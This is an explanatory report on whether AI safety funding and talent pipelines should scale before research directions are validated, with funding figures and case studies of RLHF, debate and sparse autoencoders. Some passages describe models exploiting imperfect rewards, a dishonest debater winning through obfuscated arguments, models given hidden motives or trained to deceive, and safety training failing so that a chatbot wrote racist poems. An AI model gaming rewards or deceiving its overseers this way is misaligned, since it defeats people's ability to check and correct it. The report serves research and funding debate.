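# Scaling AI safety organisations and talent pipelines before research directions are validated

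## The question and the pace of growth

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems act in ways their makers did not intend. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, published *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), an account of how fast its grants are growing. The foundation, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. In 2024 it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (the recruiting, training and shared infrastructure that bring people into a field). It committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more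 than in all of 2025.

Individual grants have grown too. Most of the grants above $20 million that the foundation has ever made to reduce global catastrophic risks, a category that includes AI and pandemics, date from 2026. Its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory known for its work on AI control, or safeguards meant to hold even if a model works against its operators. They also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which gathers data on AI progress and is roughly tripling its capacity. That is more than double what the foundation gave Epoch in the previous four years. The largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to a new organisation, Resolution. Because such grants run for several years, the $1 billion overstates what safety organisations will spend in 2026.

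Decisions have also become faster. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, received an initial $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, and the approval came 12 days after the first conversation. The institute hopes to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and to reach 30 to 100 by September 2027, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make such decisions. If they distributed $1 billion a year, each would handle $17 million to $33 million on average.

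Nobody has yet shown which lines of research will keep much more capable AI systems safe. Rapid growth now could produce more of the work that will matter, or it could commit people and money to ideas that should have been tested for longer first.

### Who does the work, and how people enter it

The best-known part of AI safety is alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Researchers divide the work into directions, or agendas, each of which pairs a problem with an approach to it. People organise projects, hires and grants around these directions. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. Others build evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves under pressure. A small group works on agent foundations, the mathematics of idealised goal-seeking agents.

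Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI employ safety teams. Independent nonprofits include Redwood and METR, which measures how long and difficult a task AI systems can complete. Universities house research groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Government bodies include the UK's AI Security Institute, which does its own research and funds research by others. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the institute's Alignment Project had £27 million to distribute in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and made its first awards to 60 projects in eight countries. The expansion is mostly Western. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* (October 2026) reports that independent safety work in China has almost no money and that graduates there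 find few paid posts in it.

People reach these posts through what the field calls its talent pipeline, a sequence of courses, fellowships, trial projects and first jobs. Many begin with a student group or an online course. The 80,000 Hours careers guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that BlueDot Impact, which runs such courses with a team of seven, has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and that nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. It is unknown how many would have joined the field without the course. To illustrate its case, 80,000 Hours supposes that each became about 10% more likely to join.

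The usual next step is a fellowship, a funded placement lasting some months in which a newcomer does research under a mentor. MATS (2026), probably the best known, offered ten weeks in autumn 2026 with a stipend of $5,000 a month, $8,000 a month for computing, and housing and meals. Its mentors come from AI companies and from nonprofits such as Redwood, and it has moved to three cohorts a year. AI companies also run their own fellowships, such as the Anthropic Fellows programme. The first OpenAI Safety Fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and gives outside researchers a stipend, computing support and mentors from OpenAI's staff, but no access to its internal systems. Each fellow should produce substantial work, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset (Help Net Security, *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*, 2026).

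A commenter on the forum post *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* drew up a list of the most competitive programmes with help from Anthropic's model Claude. The technical research programmes on it are those three, Astra (run by the nonprofit Constellation), the CHAI Fellowship, PIBBSS and the Iliad Fellowship. The policy programmes are Horizon (which places people in Washington), IAPS, TechCongress and a RAND programme. GovAI also trains people for governance work, and Tarbell trains journalists. Part-time, unpaid programmes such as SPAR and AI Safety Camp rank below these, and many people try research for the first time there. Constellation and Kairos, a nonprofit that supports student groups, expected about 2,000 research fellows and only about 300 fellows of other kinds to pass through all such programmes in 2026.

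### How many people work in the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the most detailed count. It lists every organisation McAleese could find and estimates the full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each, counting two half-time workers as one. The totals are about 600 FTEs in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as governance and advocacy, up from his estimates of 300 and 100 for 2022. Curves fitted to the years since 2010 give annual growth of 21% in technical FTEs and 24% in technical organisations, and a linear fit puts non-technical growth at roughly 30% a year.

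These numbers are less certain than they look. McAleese worked from staff pages, LinkedIn and published output, and he calls the final figure for each organisation an intuitive guess. He also assumed that every organisation had its present size from the day it opened, so Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers appear in his series from 2010. That makes the early figures too high and the fitted growth rate too low. The overall totals, though, are probably too low, because he counted people in recognised safety teams and organisations, which leaves out staff who work on safety only part of the time. One reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and estimated from this pattern that the current total might be 50–100% too low. BlueDot's alumni figure also suggests an undercount. If nearly 1,000 people from a single course provider hold full-time safety roles, a world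 total of 1,100 in 2025 is hard to believe, unless a safety role is defined very differently in the two sources.

No comparable count for 2026 seems to exist. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, has written that thousands of people work on misalignment, not tens of thousands. He based this on his impression of the organisations he knows, and the estimates that 80,000 Hours commissioned remain unpublished.

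Even so, the count is good enough to show that the field is young and that its funding is growing much faster than its staff. According to the founding dates in McAleese's table, organisations that opened in 2023 or later hold 243 of the 604 technical FTEs. Coefficient Giving's commitments will have risen about sixfold in two years, while a head count that grew at McAleese's rate would have risen by less than half. Part of the difference goes into computing and higher salaries, which the foundation encourages its grantees to budget for. The rest has to be spent on hiring, and the 2,000 research fellows of 2026 are the obvious candidates. They outnumber the technical workforce in McAleese's count for the previous year by more than three to one. If that workforce was twice as large as he thought, the ratio falls to about 1.7 to one, and it falls further if some people take more than one fellowship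 in the year.

### The money that may follow

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects fortunes made in AI to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. One fortieth of that would match everything Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, stressed that the $40 billion figure is a modelled projection that depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public.

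Anthropic was the first to go public, in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. An Associated Press report published by KSL valued those pledges at $112 billion at the offer price. Their value depends on Anthropic's share price, and was about $38 billion in February, when private investors valued the company at $380 billion, by the arithmetic in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches its employees' gifts of equity.

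The pledges do not bind the founders, and many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy whom the Associated Press interviewed, thinks that few technology executives have given away most of their fortunes. Charities for global health, extreme poverty and animal welfare are also courting the same donors as AI safety, and one co-founder is to give to a savings scheme for American children. Nobody has published a credible estimate of how much of the money safety research will get.

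The funding that does arrive could also stop. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely it is that the leading AI companies will lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted got an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that the field's long-standing donors, including Moskovitz, also hold much of their wealth in AI. If so, a crash would hit most of the safety budget at once. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Nonprofits that had counted on its Future Fund lost the grants they expected, and some recipients had to return money. Transformer points out that donations from Anthropic's staff would be backed by a real business and that recipients should not have to return them. An organisation that had hired ahead of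 its income would still have to shrink if the donations stopped.

The source of the money may affect which research directions grow. Critics cited by Transformer predict that donors from the AI industry will favour groups whose work suits the industry and pass over those that campaign for a halt. Most of this giving has not happened yet.

### Two hypotheses about growth

In this report, a research direction counts as validated when there is evidence that its methods work on the problem they are meant for, not only on a convenient substitute. Scaling means rapid growth in staff, budget, trainees or number of organisations. The dispute is about scaling before validation, and the two positions can be stated so that they exclude each other.

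The first hypothesis is that the field will do more to keep very capable systems safe if it adds people and money now than if it waits, because some of today's research directions will succeed and people trained on the others can take their skills elsewhere.

On the second view, growth entrenches immature research directions because salaries, careers and reputations come to depend on approaches chosen on weak evidence. The larger field then moves to better approaches so late, or so incompletely, that it achieves less than a smaller field that grew more slowly would have. In the extreme case, called lock-in, a whole field stays with one option because leaving has become hard, whether or not that option is best.

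Papers, budgets and head counts will rise whether growth multiplies good work or fixes research directions in place, so they cannot be used to tell which is happening. A better test is what happens after a serious negative result in a well-staffed direction. If growth multiplies good work, researchers and grants should start to move elsewhere within a year or two, and organisations should be able to change direction deliberately without falling apart. If growth fixes directions in place, hiring and renewals should continue much as before, perhaps with a more modest definition of success.

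Newcomers' choices of research direction are a second source of evidence. If the first hypothesis is right, more directions should have a serious team behind them as the field grows, including some started by former fellows whose mentors worked on something else. If the second is right, newcomers should crowd into their mentors' existing directions. McAleese's table gives a rough baseline for 2025: 122 technical FTEs in interpretability, 100 in evaluations, 11 in AI control and 8 in agent foundations. Only large shifts in a later count would be informative, because he gave each organisation a single label and so counted all 40 people at Anthropic under interpretability.

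Quality is harder to interpret. The average project could get worse while the number of excellent ones rises, which is consistent with the first hypothesis. Average quality could also be high under the second hypothesis, because a field can do careful, competent work for years on an approach that will fail when systems become more capable.

There is no slower-growing AI safety field to compare with this one, so evidence has to come from episodes within the field and from other sciences and young firms. The answer may also differ from case to case. An engineer who has learnt to build evaluations can test the next model or somebody else's safeguard, whereas a company that raised money on the promise of one technique has investors and staff who joined for that technique.

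## What it means for a safety research direction to be validated

Evidence that a safety method works comes in four grades, from weakest to strongest. The first is replication, where other researchers repeat an experiment and get the same result. The second is a baseline comparison, where the method beats techniques that are simpler and take fewer resources on a stand-in for the real problem, such as picking out harmful requests in a prepared dataset. The third is deployment evidence, which comes from systems that people use. The fourth is extrapolation, a reason to expect the method to keep working on systems more capable than the people who oversee them.

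How much of this evidence a direction needs depends on its purpose. Someone who wants today's chatbots to refuse requests for weapon designs needs only deployment evidence. The dispute about growth concerns much more capable systems, and for that purpose a direction without evidence of extrapolation remains unvalidated, whatever other evidence supports it. A direction also need not meet the grades in order. A company can deploy a method that nobody has compared with a baseline, and a mathematician can study superhuman systems without running an experiment.

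### Why extrapolation is hard to show in advance

A direct test would need a system more capable than its overseers, and a failure at that point could do real harm. Geoffrey Irving, co-founder and chief scientist of Resolution, told 80,000 Hours that AI companies have gathered all their evidence on models that are still subhuman in many ways. People can supervise the training of such models. He expects something like a phase shift once models pass human level, because the overseers will no longer understand what they are rewarding. He thinks nobody knows whether good behaviour will survive that shift.

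Irving says he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, were already arguing about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as its makers scaled it up. The main question is whether trends below human level reliably predict what happens above it. Irving accepts that better models may generalise better, but would not rely on this much. He has a professional interest in the question, since Resolution exists to do work he thinks the companies neglect. Still, his factual premise is hard to dispute, because no superintelligent system exists to collect data from.

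Researchers therefore rely on substitutes, which Irving calls ways to "buy the future". They can study the most advanced models available, as the companies mostly do. They can also design a small experiment around an obstacle they expect to meet later, or work out what follows from a mathematical model of a superhuman system. But the best current models are still the wrong kind of system, the small experiment may capture the wrong obstacle, and the mathematics may omit something important.

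People in AI safety often call their field pre-paradigmatic. The term comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, who used "paradigm" for an achievement that a scientific community takes as its model for posing and solving problems. Until a field has one, its researchers disagree about which questions matter and what would count as an answer. In AI safety, this means two competent people can accept the same experimental result and still disagree about whether it bears on superhuman systems.

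Some conclude that it is a mistake to ask for proof of usefulness so early. A commenter on Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that hardly anyone could have predicted the benefits of the most important breakthroughs beforehand. By this argument, Newton and Darwin could not have forecast the effects of theories they had yet to invent. This is a good reason to let individual researchers choose what to work on, but it is less helpful to a funder who has to decide which of many unproven ideas should get fifty staff.

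### Human feedback: proven in products

There is strong evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works in deployed systems, but very little evidence that its success will extrapolate beyond them. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers from a language model. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. OpenAI used RLHF to build ChatGPT, and AI companies have since relied on it and methods derived from it to make models follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

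Training pushes a model towards whatever scores well, and the score is only as good as the person or model that gives it. Irving compares this to Go, where a program that trains only against a weak opponent of fixed strength learns to exploit that opponent and then loses badly to a strong one. Similarly, a model that trains for long enough against an imperfect reward becomes good at earning the reward and bad at the underlying task. For example, raters who cannot check a long proof will tend to reward the version that looks right.

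Safety training can fail to carry over to a new task even in systems well below human level. Around 2022 Irving worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that mostly answered factual questions and had learned fairly well to avoid racist remarks. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it stayed civil on factual questions but readily wrote horrible racist poems. The team could see what had gone wrong because anyone can recognise a racist poem, but the overseers of a superhuman system might not notice such a failure.

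The companies plan to supplement human raters. Irving describes their strategy as a mixture of training models to have good character, using models to help supervise other models, and monitoring them closely. He thinks it could work but knows of no strong argument that it will.

### Mathematical theory: only as good as its assumptions

A proof covers every system that meets its assumptions, including systems nobody has built, so theoretical work can directly address whether safety results extend to future systems. But even a correct proof may not apply to real systems, because they may not meet its assumptions.

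Debate, a proposed way of supervising superhuman systems, shows how this happens. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than the truth, so that training rewards honesty. The hope is reasonable if each debater can find any flaw in the other's case. Beth Barnes, whom Irving had hired at OpenAI, tested the idea with human debaters, who argued about physics problems before a judge who did not know the answer. She found and fixed several ways for a dishonest debater to win, then found one she could not fix. The dishonest debater gave a long, complicated argument containing an error that neither side could locate. The honest debater could say only that there was probably a flaw somewhere, and the dishonest debater could reply that an opponent who knew of a flaw should be able to point it out.

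Researchers call these obfuscated arguments. An AI system far more capable than any person would still have limits, so two such systems could end up in the same position as Barnes's debaters. Irving thinks that the problem threatens every method in which models help to supervise stronger models, and that nobody can currently prove that any of them would work, even in a toy setting. Experiments with today's models do not settle the matter either, because their debates lose accuracy after a couple of exchanges, whereas human debaters can keep going for hours.

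Theory can therefore support extrapolation only by showing that a method will work if the system has certain properties, and someone still has to find out whether the system has them.

### Sparse autoencoders: a direction that grew first

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a tool for reading what a language model represents internally. They are the most instructive of the three cases because researchers adopted them widely before anyone had carefully compared them with simpler methods.

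Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each word or piece of a word. In the version of Google's Gemma 2 with about two billion parameters, the list has 2,304 entries. A single entry usually responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is because the model has more features (roughly, concepts) than entries and represents each feature as a direction that runs through many entries.

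An SAE is a small separate network that tries to recover those features. Its encoder turns the activation *h* into a much longer list *z*, with 73,728 entries in a typical SAE for that model, of which all but a few hundred at most are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds an approximation, *ĥ* = *b* + *Dz*, where *b* is a constant and each column of *D* is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

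‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*Ω(*z*).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "legal terminology". Some hoped eventually to list everything a model represents and check the list for anything dangerous, a plan known as enumerative safety.

Interest spread quickly after the first results on small models in 2023. Anthropic scaled the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI to GPT-4. In April 2024 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them, and it later released Gemma Scope, a free collection of trained SAEs. Wiblin, summarising an interview with the team's leader, Neel Nanda, called SAEs the field's biggest bet. One early objection came from *EIS XIII*, a May 2024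 review of Anthropic's work, which argued that illustrative examples did not show SAEs to be competitive for practical safety tasks.

### The 2025 tests against simpler probes

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, all on Nanda's team, published such a comparison in 2025. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to serve ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those seen in training. They expected SAEs to do well because a detector built on a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on patterns that happen to hold only in the training data.

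The rival method was a linear probe, one of the simplest tools available. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, with weights chosen to separate harmful from harmless examples. The team trained on 4,046 prompts. The hard test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, including jailbreaks (wording designed to trick a model into complying) that were absent from training. Some were harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of key words in a dangerous question.

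The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the hard test, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector based on a single SAE feature could not fit even the training set. A detector using about 20 features was nearly perfect on familiar data but distinctly worse on the hard test, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. When the team gave a linear probe only the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, the probe's score on the hard test fell by 0.04 to 0.05, so the reconstruction lacked information that mattered for the task.

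The comparison was unfair to SAEs in one respect, because the team had used them to find flaws in its own data. One SAE feature responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless prompts contained questions. If the team hadn't fixed this, the linear probe might have relied on the same difference and done worse on new data. "Harmful intent" may also not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses, in which case even a perfect SAE might do worse than the probe. The team came to doubt its original reasoning on this point.

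A broader test pointed the same way. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding SAE probes to five standard methods improved performance on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. With plentiful, balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered average performance. They had expected SAEs to help when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, but found no overall gain there either. On eight tasks where the test data differed in kind from the training data, ordinary probes generalised better. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they reported that SAEs had repeatedly looked promising at first but lost their advantage when compared with a strong baseline.

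Smith and colleagues wrote that their own results persuaded them to change course only when combined with Kantamneni's work and other groups' negative results on removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour. The clear successes were few and mostly involved simple concepts. The team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority, speculated that the field had over-invested in it, and turned to other projects, including the study of models deliberately trained to deceive. By December 2025 the change had become a general policy. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described a move away from complete reverse-engineering and towards work that researchers can check on today's models. In an accompanying statement, Google DeepMind advised people to design new methods only after simple ones had failed.

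This is a clear example of a well-staffed team responding quickly to bad news, as the first hypothesis about growth predicts. But the team had run the test itself, and its members could move to other projects without leaving their employer.

### The replies, and where the method stands in 2026

Some critics thought the test measured the wrong thing. One commenter on the post pointed out that the team had started with a human concept and looked for it in the model. SAEs are attractive because they might find the concepts the model itself uses, which could differ slightly from ours. On this view, a fairer test would be to predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it is about to refuse.

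Another commenter, a co-author of the well-known SAE paper *Sparse Feature Circuits*, granted that anyone who had hoped for enumerative safety should reconsider. He had always expected less of SAEs, and still thought they were useful where nobody can collect the labelled data that a probe requires. He and his colleagues had used SAE features, with no data labelled for gender, to stop a classifier from relying on gender. He conceded that a simple method based on deleting words also did well on that task, which made the result weaker evidence than he had thought. His argument for SAEs seems sound, since a probe can only find what somebody has already thought to label, but it still needs a demonstration on a problem that simple methods cannot solve.

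Later work has cast doubt on the measurements themselves. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs in which they held some components at or near random values. If the standard scores measure what an SAE has learned, these handicapped versions should do much worse. They did almost as well:

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | SAE with randomised parts |
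|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted editing of the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features to count how many an SAE recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four leading designs found only 7–9% of them, although their reconstructions accounted for 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth found 43%. A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features. Recovery can also depend on assumptions about how common the features are. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) cites a training method grounded in theory that recovered every feature in an artificial test when its settings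 covered the true range of feature frequencies, and 3.9% when they did not.

Work on SAEs has continued despite this. Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies, many of them from 2026, though that figure overstates the amount of safety work because many of the studies concern translation, document retrieval and other ordinary language tasks. The DeepMind team itself released a larger collection for the newer Gemma 3 models in December 2025. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) described the release as a response to a surge of research that used SAEs.

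Anthropic still uses SAEs to study worrying behaviour in its models. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) called them valuable for this but unwieldy, since even a short transcript produces thousands of feature activations, many of them about trivia such as syntax. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme tried averaging over a whole turn of conversation. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a description of the turn 77% of the time, but they were less useful for identifying which of ten turns they came from, with 74% correct against 95% for the usual kind. The study compared two kinds of SAE with each other, so it does not show whether either is better than a simpler tool.

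Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a possible successor, in which one copy of a model describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic tested this on a model that it had given a hidden motive. Auditors with the new tool, but without the model's training data, found the motive 12–15% of the time, against less than 3% with other interpretability tools. The test compared the tool with alternatives on a task close to its intended use, but the setting was artificial and the tool usually failed. The descriptions are also sometimes false, and producing them is expensive.

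In line with this record, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend that researchers who know what to look for start with an ordinary probe, and that those who want to change a model's output first try editing the activations directly. In one comparison on controlling the language of a model's answers, direct editing scored 84.5 and editing with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) scored 42.3, though differences in set-up may explain part of the gap. SAEs make more sense when a researcher does not yet know what to look for. They also warn that editing a feature can change a model's answer through a route the model does not normally use, so a successful edit does not prove that anyone understands the model.

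In terms of the four grades, SAEs have some replicated uses, such as finding flaws in datasets, but they have done worse than baselines in most careful comparisons. Companies use them on real models without having shown that simpler tools would do worse. SAEs also miss many features of artificial data, so there is little reason to be confident that they would work on superhuman systems.

### Who can run the decisive tests

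If only a large team with a great deal of computing power can validate a direction, a funder who waits for validation before paying for growth will wait forever, because the validation depends on that growth. If a few people can run a test that could show the direction doesn't work, the funder can reasonably ask for that test first.

Small teams can test most claims about SAEs. Kantamneni and Engels did their study in Nanda's stream of the MATS fellowship. Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE on a single graphics processor in about 12 hours. If they trained all three main designs, and three randomised versions of each, at all five listed settings, that makes 60 runs, or 30 days on one processor. Many university groups could afford this. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs that Google DeepMind and others had already paid to train, but the experiments of Korznikov and colleagues suggest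 that researchers could have made useful comparisons on smaller models without that investment. Cost does not explain why the field took up SAEs before testing them. Researchers need a company's cooperation only to test the claim that SAEs help to audit the most advanced models, since outsiders cannot see inside those models.

Evidence that RLHF works in deployed products required capable models, paid raters and a very large number of users, which no small group could have supplied. A funder who insisted on that evidence before any growth would never have got it. No amount of funding can directly test whether a method will work on future systems, because those systems do not exist yet. Small teams can still contribute by building experiments in which the judge is deliberately too weak and observing what goes wrong.

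Scale may help with some parts of theoretical work but not others. One person can check a proof, and Barnes found the most serious known problem with debate by watching people argue, without large models. Finding new proofs may take more people and computing power, which is part of Resolution's bet. No team, small or large, can observe today whether a future system will satisfy a proof's assumptions.

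In all three cases it is much easier to find a failure than to establish success. If a direction makes a claim that can be tested on current models, a funder can therefore ask for replication and an honest baseline comparison before the direction grows. Requiring proof that results extrapolate beyond current models would rule out every existing direction, so after those checks funders have to judge which arguments and partial results deserve more people.

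## The case for growing before directions are validated

The case for fast growth is that a field that waits for validated research directions may lose more through delay and missed ideas than a fast-growing field loses on work that comes to nothing. The argument has six premises. Different people defend different ones, and some are much stronger than others.

Most of these people have a stake in the conclusion. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads the MATS fellowship, declared an obvious conflict of interest at the top of *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) and warned that many of his claims had thin support. Marius Hobbhahn wrote *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) just after starting Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and called the piece certainly biased. Asya Bergal, who wrote *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), works on the Coefficient Giving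 team that funds MATS. All three know the hiring market better than outsiders, but much of their evidence comes from programmes they run or pay for.

### 1. Dangerous capability may arrive within years

Coefficient Giving is hurrying partly because it thinks transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did) may arrive within the next few years. The head of its AI grantmaking cites rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of coding agents and the revenue of AI companies, but admits to being uncertain about the forecast.

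The sooner dangerous systems arrive, the larger the share of each newcomer's work the field loses by delaying recruitment. Suppose newcomers need a year to become useful and dangerous systems arrive in three years. If the field recruits today, it gets two years of work from each newcomer, and if it waits a year it gets one. If dangerous systems are ten years away, the field loses only one year of work out of nine by waiting.

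Short timelines also make newcomers less valuable, though. A commenter on Bergal's essay, who expected AI to surpass top human experts in 2028, guessed that half of the people who start in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability, but accepted that this worry applies much less to policy and communications. Elsewhere in the discussion, when somebody asked whether short timelines should count against recruiting and training people at all, one participant answered that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of first getting involved. This participant saw a problem mainly for work with much younger people, such as high-school students. The answer doesn't address how long people can keep contributing before AI systems do the same work better.

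The premise therefore best supports hiring people who can contribute almost immediately, such as experienced engineers. It gives less support to long training pipelines, because they help only if there are several years left, and the more years there are, the less harm a delay does.

### 2. Organisations need calendar time

New organisations need time to hire and plan, however much money they have. Coefficient Giving concludes that resources these organisations receive today are worth more than resources that arrive in two years. It expects a large increase in philanthropic money and wants organisations to be ready to spend it well.

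Jeff Kaufman reached a similar conclusion as a private donor in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025). He usually gives away half his income, and was considering using his savings to give more. He thought Anthropic's employees might soon give billions to the causes he supports, so his own money would do much more good before theirs arrived. His argument relies on diminishing returns and would hold even if organisations could expand instantly. Both arguments are weaker if the expected money never comes.

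Hobbhahn disagreed with advice he had heard to treat present research as almost irrelevant and save a "war chest" for the final period before very capable systems arrive. He argued that experiments on current models already give relevant feedback, and that a funder who planned to spend more than half its budget in the final year would still need people to spend it on. The advice has some merit if evidence from today's models does not carry over to those later systems.

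His second answer is stronger because a funder cannot hire experienced researchers at short notice. But it supports training people and building tools, which a funder can do while leaving the choice of research direction open.

### 3. Several directions can already absorb people

Kidd thinks the field has enough good ideas to employ many more people. His examples include AI control, scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems that outperform them), governance, interpretability and removing dangerous knowledge from models. He also thinks there is room for more evaluation organisations. By his count, only three or four of decent size examine a large and changing set of models, and newcomers could specialise in biological risk, cyberattacks or manipulation.

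Hobbhahn went further and argued that a new group does not need its own agenda. It could spend a year replicating other people's work or taking on projects that established groups had no time for, and develop its own ideas later. He proposed a starter package of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a group of up to five, to cover salaries, computing and an office for about a year. He thought the opportunity cost was minimal, because many of the people would otherwise do no safety work, and those whose organisation failed could join another.

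When he wrote, the field seemed to be turning capable people away. Apollo had just begun hiring, and he thought its applicants alone could staff a handful of new organisations. His best guess was that there were 2 to 20 times as many suitable people as places. The low figure was for people who could contribute within a month, and the high figure was for those who could contribute within six months given decent mentorship. He admitted he had no solid method for the estimate.

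Ajeya Cotra, then the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on technical safety grants, explained in a comment why funding did not follow automatically. She could not evaluate all the plausible proposals. New organisations, especially those with young founders, also tended to bring complications that academic grants did not, so she set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding the same person to train.

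The funder's attitude has since changed. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) is a public call for founders of ambitious safety initiatives, backed by talent scouts and a bounty for successful referrals. Many new organisations have also opened. Those founded in 2023 or later employed two-fifths of the technical workforce in McAleese's 2025 count.

Even so, applicants outnumber places. Kidd reports that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Applications to become a fellow grow 1.8-fold a year, while what he calls deployed research talent grows 1.25-fold. If both rates continued, applications per working researcher would double about every two years. That doesn't prove that a growing number of capable people are going unused, because one person can apply to a dozen programmes and many applicants may be unsuitable.

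MATS fellows seem to do well afterwards. Hobbhahn had wanted at least half of them to find jobs immediately after the programme, and Kidd now puts the share of alumni working on AI safety at about 80%, though he does not say how long they took to find those jobs. The shortage of places may now mostly affect people who never get into a fellowship.

The field has also grown far more slowly than Hobbhahn wanted. He compared AI safety with the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people, and the Apollo programme, which employed 400,000, and concluded that the field should grow tenfold roughly every two years. At the 21% a year that McAleese estimates, tenfold growth would take 12 years. The comparison with Manhattan and Apollo is loose, because most of their workers built and operated things, and nobody knows how many researchers an unsolved scientific problem needs.

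Some critics accept that these directions can employ more people but doubt that this will make AI safer. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in a comment on Kidd's essay that the applied safety work that scales so easily has made almost no difference. He thinks Kimi K2, a Chinese model, is about as aligned as Anthropic's models and as likely to be safe if its makers scale it up to superintelligence. He gave no measurements to support this judgement. Even if he is right about the models, the makers of Kimi K2 could have learned from safety research that other companies published, so the similarity would not show that the research was useless.

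Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected more narrowly that founders need good judgement about their field even when they work within an existing direction. He expects most attempts to start interpretability organisations to fail. Kidd replied that many failures are normal where people start many companies.

Failures also use up grantmakers' time. Coefficient Giving says its staff time is the main limit on its impact, so Hobbhahn is too optimistic in calling the opportunity cost minimal. The premise is most convincing for organisations whose usefulness does not depend on an unproven method, such as the incident investigators and independent auditors that Project Tailwind cites from other industries.

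### 4. Later stages can filter out weak entrants

Kidd says he does not really understand the worry that fast growth will dilute the field. If introductory courses attract weak candidates, selective programmes and grantmakers can reject them at the next stage. Forums can moderate poor posts, and as a last resort funders can slow growth by giving less. MATS has become stricter with mentors as well as fellows. It accepted all mentor applicants in summer 2022 and 27% for winter 2026.

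Habryka replied that many of the people a programme rejects still want the money and standing that the field offers, so they learn to resemble the candidates selectors want. Selectors then find it harder to recognise good applicants, just as used-car buyers struggle to tell good cars from bad ones when every seller claims to have a good one. He sees the same process in the pressure on elite universities to lower admission standards and inflate grades.

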